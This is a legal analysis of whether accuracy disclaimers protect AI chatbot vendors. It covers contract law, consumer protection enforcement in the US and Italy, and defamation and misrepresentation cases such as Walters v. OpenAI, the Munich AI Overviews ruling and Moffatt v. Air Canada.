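Maine's version of section 2-316, published by the Maine Legislature, goes further. It generally bars sellers and manufacturers from excluding or modifying the implied warranties on "consumer goods and services", or limiting consumers' remedies for breach of them. The mention of services helps chatbot users, but they would still have to show that an implied warranty arose, and the underlying provisions on merchantability and fitness cover sales of goods.

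### Did the customer agree to the terms?

A warranty disclaimer or liability cap in an online contract binds only customers who agreed to it, though they need not have read it. American courts usually ask whether the user knew about the terms or received reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and then did something that clearly showed agreement. Ticking a box beside a visible link to the terms is strong evidence of agreement, but using a site with only a faint link at the bottom of the page, and no indication that use means acceptance, is weak evidence.

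Whether a warranty disclaimer or damages cap binds a user can depend on the sign-up screen. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California held that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen of xAI's chatbot Grok gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the company's terms, so xAI could not use them to move a user's privacy suit to Texas. The dispute was about where to sue, but a liability cap in the same terms would face the same objection. An accuracy disclaimer beside the answer, however, can serve as a warning without the user's agreement.

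Vendors also change their terms. According to Fortnow and Kim, OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed the company to post a new version on its website and treated continued use as acceptance. A customer who joined before a damages cap was added could argue that posting it was not adequate notice. The vendor would have a better case if it had emailed customers or required them to accept the new terms in a pop-up.

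Minors can usually cancel their contracts, with exceptions such as contracts for necessities. In most American states, they can do so until a reasonable time after they turn 18. If the user in the tenfold-dose case were 16, cancelling could remove the liability cap, the warranty disclaimer and the arbitration clause. But it would also remove any contractual promise the vendor made, so the user would have to sue in tort. Some courts have refused to let minors cancel inconvenient terms while continuing to use the service.

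### Consumers in the European Union

The EU's Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) covers both digital content and digital services supplied to consumers, so it avoids the American problem of deciding whether a chatbot counts as goods. It also covers many free services if the consumer provides personal data, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or comply with the law.

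The service must match the contract and also meet an objective standard. It must be fit for the usual purposes of services of that type and have the quality and performance consumers can reasonably expect. The company's public statements, including advertisements, generally help determine what consumers can reasonably expect.

Article 8(5) allows a company to supply something below the objective standard only if it specifically tells the consumer, when they make the contract, that a particular characteristic falls short, and the consumer accepts that departure "expressly and separately". The Directive's recitals suggest that ticking a box or pressing a button could be enough, but one click to accept an entire set of terms would not be a separate acceptance.

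"Can make mistakes" does not meet these conditions, because it does not identify a particular characteristic and the user in Munich never accepted it separately. A vendor could instead require users to tick a box beside a statement such as "This service does not check drug doses against a medical reference and often gets them wrong". Even then, the vendor could not use that acceptance to excuse any other defect.

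The user still has to prove that the chatbot fell below the standard. If every comparable chatbot occasionally gives wrong doses, the vendor may argue that a consumer should expect such errors and that Article 8(5) is irrelevant. The user would have a stronger case if competing products checked doses, or if the vendor had advertised accurate medical answers.

Under the Directive, users can have the fault corrected, get a price reduction or end the contract. For most users, a price reduction would be worth no more than their subscription fee. National law determines whether they can also claim the hospital bill as damages.

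The Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13/EEC) covers the liability cap. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes limits on liability for death or injury caused by the company, and inappropriate limits on the consumer's rights if the company performs badly. A $100 cap on a claim for a serious overdose would therefore be hard to defend.

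If a term is unfair, the rest of the contract normally continues without it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, so a vendor whose cap is too low risks having no cap. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" may not make the term enforceable, because the Directive requires plain, intelligible language and consumers cannot tell from that phrase which rights they have.

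Neither directive gives these rights to businesses such as the clinic, although individual EU countries may protect them under national law.

### Consumers and businesses in the United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that a consumer pays for to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. The law firm EM Law (2026) notes that a contract cannot override these rights, which makes AI disclaimers much harder to enforce against consumers than against businesses. People who use a free chatbot generally do not have these rights unless it came with something they paid for.

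A disclaimer can still affect what counts as satisfactory. Under the Act, a flaw does not count if the company specifically pointed it out to the consumer before the contract was made. A vendor would argue that its accuracy disclaimer did this. The user could reply that the disclaimer was too general because it did not mention wrong doses, or that it appeared only after sign-up.

British courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot is digital content or a service. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality, but a company providing a service only has to use reasonable care and skill, which is a weaker guarantee. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the court in *Kompaktwerk v LivePerson* ruled that time-limited cloud software is a service, but that case was about commercial agents and does not settle the issue for consumers. OpenAI's European terms promise reasonable skill and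 care, while Anthropic's British terms refer to satisfactory quality.

The 2015 Act bars a company from limiting its liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence, however a court classifies the chatbot. This applies to notices as well as contract terms, so an on-screen disclaimer could not limit that liability. Other terms do not bind consumers if they fail a fairness test similar to the EU's.

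For businesses, the main statute is the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which prevents companies from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A limit on liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable, and the company relying on it has to prove this. Courts consider both sides' bargaining strength and what they knew or should have known when they made the contract. If the limit is a sum of money, courts also consider whether the company could have paid more or obtained insurance.

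The clinic would have a better chance under this Act than under the decision in Marquette's case. It could argue that a large vendor could insure against losses far above $6,000 and that a small clinic had no chance to negotiate. The vendor would point out that the clinic could have checked the dose before ordering $40,000 of stock. The Act does not cover every international contract, so the clinic would first have to show that it covered this one.

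EM Law describes another defense, contractual estoppel, which prevents customers from denying facts they accepted in the contract. If the clinic had agreed that not all outputs would be accurate, it might be unable to sue merely because one was wrong. A claim that the vendor had carelessly removed a dose check would be harder to block. The firm similarly says that a supplier that does not guarantee virus-free software could still be liable for a disastrous virus it could easily have avoided.

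Two Singapore lawyers discuss a similar reasonableness test in the Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025). They doubt that a court would uphold a standard clause denying responsibility for AI errors, because Singapore's High Court has called it negligent to rely on AI output without checking it. But that case was about a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by an AI tool, so a vendor could use it to argue that the clinic, as the user, should have checked the output.

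### Should courts enforce these contracts at all?

Fortnow and Kim argue that courts should stop treating standard-form terms for AI products as contracts. Courts would enforce only the parts that license the product and govern its use, and would treat the rest as company policy, so "as is" clauses and liability caps would no longer displace the default rules. Fortnow and Kim would also apply product liability law to all AI systems, and the Code to AI products and, where appropriate, by analogy to services.

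Their main reason is that consumers do not meaningfully agree to these terms. They cite a study in which more than 95% of participants did not read a contract, and add that people are especially unlikely to read terms they have to click or scroll to see. They also compare ChatGPT with Google Sheets, an online spreadsheet that Google supplies "as is", with its liability capped at $200 or the fees paid, whichever is greater. They say Sheets rarely miscalculates, while ChatGPT creates its own content and makes significant errors.

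The evidence about reading is strong, but it applies to Google Sheets as much as to ChatGPT, so it is an argument against consumer form contracts in general. The comparison of error rates does give a reason to single out AI, but that reason weakens as models improve. Fortnow and Kim wrote when GPT-4 was poor at mathematics, but the leading models no longer are. Their point that a chatbot can produce harmful content that nobody asked for is less dated.

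Terms about use would also be difficult to separate from terms about liability. OpenAI's requirement that users evaluate outputs is an instruction for using the product, but the company can also use it to shift blame for a wrong answer to users.

The case is weaker for business customers. Many have staff who can read a contract, and some can negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance. Without a cap, a customer paying $6,000 a year could claim millions for a failed project. Vendors might then raise prices for everyone or turn away customers such as clinics. But a small clinic may have no more power to change the terms than a consumer does.

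Removing the terms would also achieve little if the default law gave the customer no claim. If a chatbot is a service, removing "as is" may leave the customer with only a right to reasonable care. The proposal therefore depends on courts or legislators extending the Code's warranties to AI services.

European consumer law is a less drastic alternative. It keeps the contract in force but guarantees minimum rights and removes particular terms. American states could adopt a similar rule for consumer AI services by banning caps on damages for personal injury and requiring vendors to get separate consent to any specific shortfall in quality. The user could then claim the whole hospital bill if the vendor was liable, but the clinic's $6,000 cap would still apply.

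## Can a company advertise accuracy and disclaim it in the small print?

A vendor that advertises accuracy can sometimes disclaim that promise in its contract, but the advertisement may still be unlawful. Deception law applies to the impression an advertisement gives, and customers do not waive its protection by accepting an "as is" clause. In the EU, a company can also break the law by saying too little about errors, even if it never claimed to be accurate. Italy's competition authority accused DeepSeek of this in 2025.

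### How American law treats fine print

Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers an advertisement as a whole when deciding whether it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Accurate information in the text may not correct a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. A routine disclaimer may not correct a deceptive message either. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so a company that advertised a 98% accuracy rate would have difficulty arguing that the number didn't matter to buyers.

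Under the FTC's later guidance on online advertising, companies can use a disclosure to qualify a claim but not to contradict it. Suppose a vendor advertises that its chatbot "always gives the right dose" and prints "can make mistakes" underneath. The notice contradicts the claim, so the vendor has to change the claim. If the vendor instead advertised the right dose "in 98% of our tests" and added that the tests covered only adults, the addition would qualify the claim. It would need to be easy to read and close to the figure, since few buyers would look for it in the terms of use.

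Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it, and a disclaimer does not substitute for one. The FTC can therefore act against an accuracy claim without establishing the product's true error rate if the company had no adequate evidence for the number it advertised.

### Claims that AI companies could not support

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) quotes the company's promise that customers could "sue anyone at the press of a button". According to the FTC (2025), the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check its work. The FTC's complaint also challenged a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website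 using only the customer's email address.

The commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the FTC's replies to public comments, explains that the order also covers performance claims about other professional services. DoNotPay would therefore need evidence before relaunching the chatbot as a "robot doctor".

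Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleges in its analysis of the settlement, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), that the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although customers used it on marketing copy. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the tool was right only about 53% of the time. A general notice that results may vary would not have told customers that the tool was close to guessing on the kind of text they submitted. A clear statement that the 98% applied only to academic writing might have warned them, provided Workado had evidence for it.

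The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). The order requires Workado to have and keep competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work. Workado also had to email customers a letter drafted by the FTC. CyberScoop quotes the draft: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." The settlement did not require refunds, but the FTC noted when it announced the case that each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

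Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used its product. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces advertised its rate of hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in an AI system's output, as below 0.001% for "critical" ones and below one per 100,000 for "severe" ones.

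The two rates are the same, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. To interpret them, a hospital would need to know what made an error "critical" or "severe", and whether the company counted errors per summary or per statement. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, it implied fewer than about 54 severe errors in total, whereas a true rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 5,400.

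The attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces agreed to define its metrics clearly in its advertising. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that it could instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and stood by its numbers. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement would last five years, although the attorney general could rescind it on request after one.

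Because all three companies settled, no court decided whether their claims were deceptive or whether better small print could have qualified them. The cases do show that regulators ask for evidence for such claims. But the sums were small, and none of the settlements compensates someone injured by a wrong answer. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they have to rely on state law.

States have also acted against makers of general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025 Texas began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools, although both companies displayed notices that users were talking to AI. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026. A statement about safety is usually harder to challenge than a figure like Workado's, because a company can defend a vague assurance as opinion or praise. A specific claim such as "tested by doctors for use by teenagers"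 is either true or false. To challenge a safety statement, a state would have to show what reasonable users took it to mean, and an on-screen disclaimer would be part of the evidence.

### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

A dispute in California comes closer to testing whether a disclaimer can make up for a misleading claim. Tesla sold driver assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The cars still needed an attentive driver, and Tesla said on its website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

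In July 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It argued that the disclaimer contradicted the product names and "does not cure the violation". Tesla defended the names by pointing to its disclosures and arguing that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

An administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and recommended suspending its manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. California's DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any dealer suspension. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would not face a suspension.

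By then Tesla had also renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the name now includes the main limitation. A chatbot vendor could similarly sell a "draft dosing assistant for pharmacists" instead of a "robot pharmacist" with a warning in the terms.

The comparison has limits. A driver who trusts a car too much can kill someone within seconds, and a regulator that can stop a company from selling cars has more leverage than one that can only seek an order about advertising. The case also concerned names that suggested the car could drive itself. The names "ChatGPT" and "Claude" don't suggest that the products are accurate, so a regulator would need to find a misleading claim elsewhere in the marketing.

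### What the EU requires companies to disclose

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (Directive 2005/29/EC) applies to dealings between businesses and consumers throughout the EU. As under the American test, a factually correct advertisement can still be misleading because of its overall presentation. Claims are judged by their effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. A claim is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive that person about something such as the product's risks or expected results, and is likely to affect a "transactional decision", for example whether to buy.

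The Directive also prohibits misleading omissions. A company breaks this rule if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or at the wrong time, counts as leaving it out. Authorities consider limits on space, such as a phone screen, and anything the company did to provide the information elsewhere.

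American law also covers deceptive omissions, but the FTC usually looks for an omission that makes the company's other statements misleading. The European rule starts from what the consumer needs to know, so it is easier to apply when a company has hardly advertised its chatbot.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. On April 2, 2025, it opened proceedings against two DeepSeek companies under the parts of Italy's Consumer Code that implement the Directive. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, sets out the AGCM's complaint at length.

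DeepSeek's chat window carried the notice "AI-generated, for reference only". The AGCM considered this too generic for an average consumer to understand that the chatbot might invent information. The notice was also in English, even when the user and the chatbot were writing in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no information about hallucinations.

The terms of use were much more explicit, with a warning that outputs might "contain errors or omissions" and an instruction to consult professionals about medical, legal and financial questions. But to find the terms, which were only in English, users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page and click a link under "Legal & Safety". In the AGCM's view, the terms did not make up for what was missing from the chat window.

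The authority argued that people needed this information to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors. Without it, they might choose DeepSeek in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its answers, and then make other decisions on the same basis, including ones about their health or money. As PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) points out, this reasoning treats the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even if the user pays nothing.

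DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It said it met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources, according to the AGCM's (2025) decision. It also argued that users were already well informed because a second notice appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. That notice, too, said only that the response was AI-generated and "for reference only". DeepSeek offered the service free and had run no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the case was about what it had failed to disclose.

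The company then offered four commitments:

- It would keep a banner in Italian below the chat box, with a link to the terms, telling users to always check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The same warning would appear on the sign-up page, before the button to register.
- Answers on sensitive subjects, including medicine, law and finance, would carry an additional notice telling users to check their accuracy.
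- Users in Italy would see the full terms in Italian by default.
- DeepSeek would work to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further on specialized questions and answers, and giving them access to current information from authoritative sources.

The AGCM accepted the commitments on December 16, 2025. It considered the new banner an improvement because it was in Italian, was easier to see, and included a warning that answers might be inaccurate and an instruction to "always" check them. The authority welcomed the promise to improve the models, but said the information measures were already enough to address its complaint.

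The AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 days from notification to report back. The measures have no end date. If DeepSeek fails to comply, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated failures, it can suspend the business for up to 30 days.

The case also led to a dispute between the two Italian regulators. AGCOM declined to give the AGCM an opinion, saying that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and came under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM disagreed. It typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida with a similar title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. The AGCM added that consumer law would apply even if the Digital Services Act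 did too. AGCOM reserved the right to take its own action, so a chatbot company may have to satisfy both regulators about the same warning.

### Later cases in Italy

The AGCM opened a similar case in June 2025 against Mistral over its chatbot Le Chat. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), the complaint was that Le Chat's windows had no warning about hallucinations on either the website or the app.

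Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate, a defense any chatbot vendor might use. It also pointed to a help page on hallucinations, a pop-up that linked to the terms, and advice in the chatbot's answers to check information or ask a professional (AGCM, 2026). The common-knowledge argument may become stronger as more people use chatbots. But a user who knows that AI makes mistakes still can't judge from that how far to trust a specific, confident answer about a drug.

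The authority never had to rule on these arguments, because Mistral offered commitments too. It agreed to show a permanent notice in Italian that Le Chat can make mistakes and users should check its answers. In the app, where space is limited, the notice mentions only "possible errors" and links to further information. Mistral also agreed to expand the warning in its terms and to translate its whole website. Unlike DeepSeek, it made no commitment to reduce errors. The AGCM accepted the package on February 17, 2026.

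The third case concerned NOVA AI, a Turkish company's app that gives users access to several other companies' chatbots. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) reports the allegation that neither the app nor its terms mentioned hallucinations, although the services it relied on warned their own users. So a business that resells access to a chatbot cannot assume that its customers will see the original vendor's disclaimer. NOVA AI agreed to add warnings and, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), to make clear that it only provides an interface to several chatbots. This case also ended without a finding of infringement.

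A fourth case is still open. On November 16, 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the AGCM had begun proceedings against Use AI, which sells a single subscription to models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The authority is examining what the company told customers about hallucinations, usage limits, and the conversion of trials into paid subscriptions, and whether it obstructed their right to cancel within 14 days. The proceedings should end within 270 days.

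### When a disclaimer is a duty

In these Italian cases, the regulator wanted an accuracy disclaimer, and DeepSeek and Mistral must now display one whether or not it helps them in a lawsuit. The decisions bind only the companies involved, as GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes about the DeepSeek case, but other vendors with Italian users can see what the regulator is likely to expect.

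The FTC declined to impose a similar duty on DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had asked it to make the company display clear disclaimers about possible inaccuracies in its legal advice. The FTC replied that its ban on misleading and unsupported claims was enough, although it required a notice to past subscribers about the limits of the legal features. It also rejected another group's request for mandatory audits.

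The FTC restricted DoNotPay's claims and the AGCM made DeepSeek disclose more, partly because DoNotPay had claimed too much and DeepSeek had said too little. The two approaches also give companies different reasons to improve their products. Under the FTC's order, DoNotPay can advertise accuracy only if it tests its chatbot and gets good results. DeepSeek can satisfy the Italian disclosure commitments with a banner, even if its error rate stays the same. It also promised to reduce hallucinations, but PPC Land notes that it only has to report that it took the promised measures, not show that errors fell measurably.

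A mandatory notice can still help the vendor later. If a user in Milan received the 50-milligram answer, DeepSeek could point out that the answer included a warning in Italian to check it. But the notice would not lower the standard that the Digital Content Directive sets for the service, because it doesn't identify a particular shortcoming and the user hasn't separately consented to one.

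## Do disclaimers defeat claims over false statements made by AI?

Courts have dealt with accuracy disclaimers most directly in defamation and misrepresentation cases. These are not product liability cases, because the claimants object to a false statement rather than a defective product, and the harm is to their finances or reputation. They matter here because a Georgia court relied on accuracy disclaimers when it rejected a claim against OpenAI, and Google has since made the same argument in other courts.

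A disclaimer affects misrepresentation and defamation claims differently. In a misrepresentation case, the claimant read the AI's answer and relied on it, so the defendant can argue that the warning made that reliance unreasonable. In a defamation case, the claimant is usually a third party who never saw the warning, so the defendant has to argue that it kept readers from taking the accusation as fact.

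### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio programs and campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, ChatGPT replied that Walters had been "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either offense.

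Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. The law professor Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew ChatGPT invented things and that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Within an hour and a half he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

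ChatGPT had also "repeatedly warned" him that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information," according to the court's order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). During the conversation, ChatGPT told him that it could not open his link to the complaint, but then summarized the complaint anyway.

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Riehl could not have understood the answer as defamatory. Judge Tracie Cason refused in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). But after the two sides had gathered evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, ending the case without a trial. Cason gave three separate reasons.

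**Defamatory meaning.** In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had already received "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT and had seen the disclaimers, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. The court also relied on the fact that Riehl himself had not believed it.

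Walters had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent, but he offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. Instead he argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would produce false statements. The court said this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it had been.

The court also found that Walters was a public figure because his program drew 1.2 million listeners every 15 minutes. He therefore had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not rebut this. The disclaimers thus also served as evidence that OpenAI had not been reckless.

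Walters admitted in his deposition that the answer had not caused him any actual damage. He couldn't get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. American courts sometimes presume damage to a reputation, but because the answer involved a matter of public concern, Walters would have had to prove actual malice for that too.

Walters would therefore have lost even if OpenAI had never warned anyone. The decision also comes from a state trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

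### What if the reader believes the answer?

In the tenfold-dose example, the chatbot falsely states that the pharmacist lost her license. The user has never caught the chatbot in an error and knows nothing about the pharmacist. He believes the accusation, changes pharmacies and tells his neighbors. Of the facts that made Riehl skeptical, only the disclaimer is present here.

*Walters* gives the vendor some support even then. The court cited "repeated disclaimers" as one reason a reasonable user would not have taken the answer as fact, and the pharmacist's customer saw a disclaimer too. But the court tied its conclusion to a reader in Riehl's position and did not have to decide whether a disclaimer alone would have been enough for someone without his experience. Goldman doubts that much can be learned from such a weak case. He also points out that if the case is read broadly, so that disclaimers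 alone prevent a statement from being defamatory, this whole type of lawsuit is "moot".

In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. This seems to match how people use information. Suppose an AI says that a pharmacist lost her license, and a notice persuades a customer that one in ten of its answers is wrong. He still has good reason to think that she probably lost it, and most people would choose another pharmacy without waiting for certainty. American libel law has long treated rumors in a similar way, so a newspaper that prints an accusation can be liable even if it adds that the accusation is unconfirmed.

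Volokh also quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 that false outputs can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them. This trust is a problem for the disclaimer defense. In 2023 a vendor could plausibly argue that no sensible person believed what a chatbot said. As chatbots improve, believing them becomes more reasonable, and a general warning becomes less useful for judging any particular answer.

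A vendor could reply that a chatbot differs from a newspaper because nobody at the company chose to make the accusation, the user asked for it in a private conversation, and the vendor told the user to check the answer. Without some protection, the vendor might have to pay for every false sentence among billions of outputs. But the requirement of fault already provides much of that protection, as it did in Walters's case. A court can accept that the pharmacist's customer took the answer as fact and still reject the defamation claim if the vendor was not careless.

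She would have an easier task than Walters on that point because she is a private individual and would normally need to show only negligence. She might do so with an expert who describes a precaution other vendors take, such as blocking accusations of misconduct against named people unless the chatbot has found a source for them. She could also prove lost business.

### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

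A year after *Walters*, a German court rejected a similar argument about what users know. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates alongside its search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary.

In January 2026 someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publishers with other companies, accused them of luring customers into subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

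The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google answered that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. According to the publishers, a similar overview still appeared on February 10.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had earlier held that a search engine generally has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that a search engine can't be expected to investigate strangers' websites.

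The Munich court held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can navigate the internet with ordinary links. The overview was also Google's own statement, because it evaluated the search results in its own words and contained claims not found on any of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anybody. The EU's Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of companies that host or link to other people's content, did not protect Google either.

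The court considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after someone complains about it, but did not need to decide because the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked.

### Did the Munich court reject a disclaimer?

Press accounts of the judgment differ on whether Google warned users. Some outlets reported that Google had shown an express warning and that the court found it insufficient. Connor, writing for Deutsche Welle, reported that readers had no indication that the content might be unreliable.

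The text of the judgment supports Connor. It describes a label reading "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), links to sources, and a three-dot icon that opened a box with information about the source, but no warning about errors. In paragraph 43, the court found that the overview contained no hint of unreliability, so users ordinarily had no reason to check it.

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can follow the links. Mistral made much the same point to the Italian competition authority. The Munich court accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway, because a speaker normally remains responsible for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts take the same approach to newspapers. Because many people read only the front page, an accurate article inside does not excuse a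 false headline that makes a complete statement. The court also observed that overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

A vendor that displays "can make mistakes" beside each answer could therefore cite the finding in paragraph 43 to distinguish its case from Google's. It might still lose, because a hurried reader may notice an accusation but miss the short warning below it, and the court's remark about usefulness applies equally to a service that tells people to verify everything.

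Persuading the court that the answer was an opinion rather than a statement of fact would not necessarily help either. The court classified the claim about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false factual claim, but still prohibited it because it rested on false facts. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

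The judgment is an interim ruling, so the publishers had only to make their case credible, for example with a sworn statement, and not prove it as in a full trial. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but rejected the publishers' request on two others. Google must pay 80% of the court costs. Connor reported that the ruling was not yet final and that Google would appeal.

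### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the claimants wanted. Walters sued for damages, so he had to prove fault, and OpenAI's warnings were evidence that it had been careful. The publishers wanted an injunction, a court order to stop, which does not require fault under German law. Google therefore could not have defended itself by showing that it had worked hard to prevent errors or had warned users about them.

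The courts also considered different readers. The Georgia court knew who had read the answer, what he had seen and what he thought of it. The Munich court considered ordinary users of a search page, many of whom would read quickly and have no connection with the publishers. A person who opens a chatbot has chosen to consult an AI system and has probably encountered a warning first, while someone who types a company's name into a search engine may just want its website.

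The Munich court also required Google to prove that several damaging factual claims were true. Google submitted negative customer reviews, but the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as sufficient evidence.

If the publishers had sued for damages in Georgia, they would have had to show negligence and probably also a loss of sales. Google's failure to act on their complaint would have strengthened their case, though. If Walters had asked a German court for an injunction, OpenAI's precautions would not have been a defense. Riehl's disbelief might not have helped OpenAI either, because the court would have considered how a typical user would understand the answer.

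### A company's own chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known misrepresentation case was against a deployer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced rate up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for a partial refund, but Air Canada refused.

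In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, found Air Canada liable to Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and had caused a loss to Moffatt, who reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

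The decision addressed whether customers must check the information they are given, although it did not concern an accuracy disclaimer. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part.

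A notice beside the chat window would have given Air Canada a better argument that Moffatt's reliance was unreasonable, though how much better may depend on the question. Air Canada sets its own refund policy, so customers can fairly expect it to describe that policy correctly. The vendor of a general-purpose chatbot has no special knowledge of a stranger's criminal record or the right dose of every drug, so a warning to check elsewhere makes more sense. *Moffatt* is therefore a stronger precedent against deployers than against vendors. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind courts even in Canada.

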